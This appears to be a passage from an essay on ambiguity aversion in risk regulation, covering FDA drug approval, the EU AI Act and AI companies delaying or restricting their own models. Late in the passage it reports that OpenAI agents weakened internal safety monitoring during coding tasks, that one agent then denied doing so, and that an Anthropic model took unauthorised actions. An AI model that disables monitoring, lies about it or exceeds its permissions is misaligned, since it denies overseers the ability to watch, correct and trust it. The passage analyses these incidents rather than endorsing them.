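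Fear of blame also explains regulators' behavior well. Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for FDA officials more than three decades before writing their article, and asked them why they would not act on their best estimates of uncertain risks. Most said they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The victims of a harmful drug are easy to see, but few people learn that a rejected drug would have saved them.

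Ambiguity makes this problem worse for the regulator even when it helps patients. In one of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's examples, a drug's average risk of a serious side effect is 1%. There is a 10% chance that the true risk will prove to be 5% or more, in which case the regulator will have to withdraw a drug it approved. In the other 90% of cases the average risk is only about 0.28%, so patients end up better off than with a drug whose risk is known to be 1%.

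Pressure can also work the other way. In October 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. The median review time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. The agency also accepts highly uncertain risks when a disease is severely disabling or likely to kill. A risky drug compares better when the alternative is worse, so the agency can accept these risks without changing its attitude to ambiguity. But attitudes may also change with the level of risk. Viscusi reports a survey of 266 business owners and managers in North Carolina who avoided ambiguity when the average risk was low and sought it when the risk was high, as a-insensitivity predicts.

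Randall points out that a regulator's ambiguity aversion is hard to distinguish from its reluctance to approve drugs that may harm too many people. The law requires the FDA to approve only drugs that are safe and effective, so its officials may be doing what the public asked of them.

### How the European Union regulates opaque AI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its strictest requirements for permitted systems mainly on what a system is for, and it does not ban systems for being opaque. A system that screens job applicants, for example, generally counts as high-risk whether or not anyone can understand how it works.

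The supplier of a high-risk system must give users enough information to interpret its output, including how accurate it is and when it might become dangerous. The supplier must also design the system so that its overseers can disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Overseers should know that they may be inclined to trust the system too much. In many cases, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. An opaque system can meet these requirements if its supplier has tested it well and its overseers have real power to overrule it.

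The Act deals with ambiguity more directly for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model could pose large-scale risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and leaves the developer to argue otherwise. Nobody can say exactly what such a model will be able to do, so lawmakers used a quantity they could measure. They may have chosen this rule out of caution about unknown odds, but a higher estimate of harm would also justify it, because larger models tend to be more capable.

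The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its stated reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were delayed, not that the systems were ambiguous.

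### Companies that restrict or delay their own models

AI companies know more about their models than regulators do, but they can't always tell what a model is capable of. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before it had established that the model needed them. The company said in its announcement that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of questions about such weapons.

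Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation here than in the other cases, because Anthropic acted on a risk it could not rule out instead of on its best estimate. But its estimate of the risk had probably risen too. According to the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests, people asked in a test to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone.

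A company that simply maximised expected value could also have added the safeguards. Suppose adding them meant a loss of 1, and releasing the model without them meant a loss of 100 if it had the dangerous capability. The safeguards would then be worth adding if the probability of that capability was above 1%, even if the company knew the probability exactly. Anthropic could also relax them later if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. It had publicly committed to matching safeguards to capabilities, so ignoring an inconclusive result would have damaged its reputation.

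In October 2026, OpenAI knew what its agents had done but said it had no satisfying explanation for why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of them then denied it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* adds that this happened during two coding tasks. OpenAI began assessing whether the cases pointed to wider risks and planned stricter safety requirements.

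An explanation would have helped OpenAI predict how often the agents might behave this way again. If they had only been too persistent in completing their tasks, clearer instructions might be enough. If they tended to avoid monitoring more generally, the same behaviour could appear where nobody had looked. Opacity therefore made the future risk ambiguous, but a company that had thought such behaviour very rare would still have had to raise its estimate after the incidents.

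OpenAI's decision to investigate suggests that it was not following the strict worst-case rule under which the engineer would give up nothing to learn the update's failure rate. A higher estimate of harm would justify stricter requirements, and OpenAI also had to reassure customers and the public.

Earlier that year, both companies had stopped some training after security incidents. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI paused for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The companies had new evidence of danger, so the simplest explanation for the pauses is that they raised their estimates of harm.

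In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that training produces. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

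Amodei could have come to expect more harm from AI even without an incident at his own company. Two months earlier, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recent months had convinced him of the need to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

His reasons for waiting also differ from those of a person facing an urn with unknown contents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. The hospital engineer may be able to change them too. Installing her update is worth 2.5 with a 15% chance of failure. If a delay let her reduce that chance to 10%, the value would rise to 10 − 50 × 0.10 = 5, so she should wait if the delay itself reduces the value by less than 2.5. She would make the same choice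 if she knew both probabilities exactly.

Competition gave Anthropic a reason not to wait. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also wanted to influence those competitors and the government. In the same essay he proposed laws to control the pace of AI development, and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration that it believed in the principles behind them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes a poll in which voters seemed receptive to regulation. The poll, by an advocacy group's sister organisation, found that likely voters in contested American districts and states strongly preferred guardrails to no regulation. A higher estimate of harm, a chance to reduce it and a wish to set an example are enough to explain the delay. Ambiguity may have added to Amodei's caution,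 but he didn't say whether he would still have waited if he had known the odds, so we can't tell.
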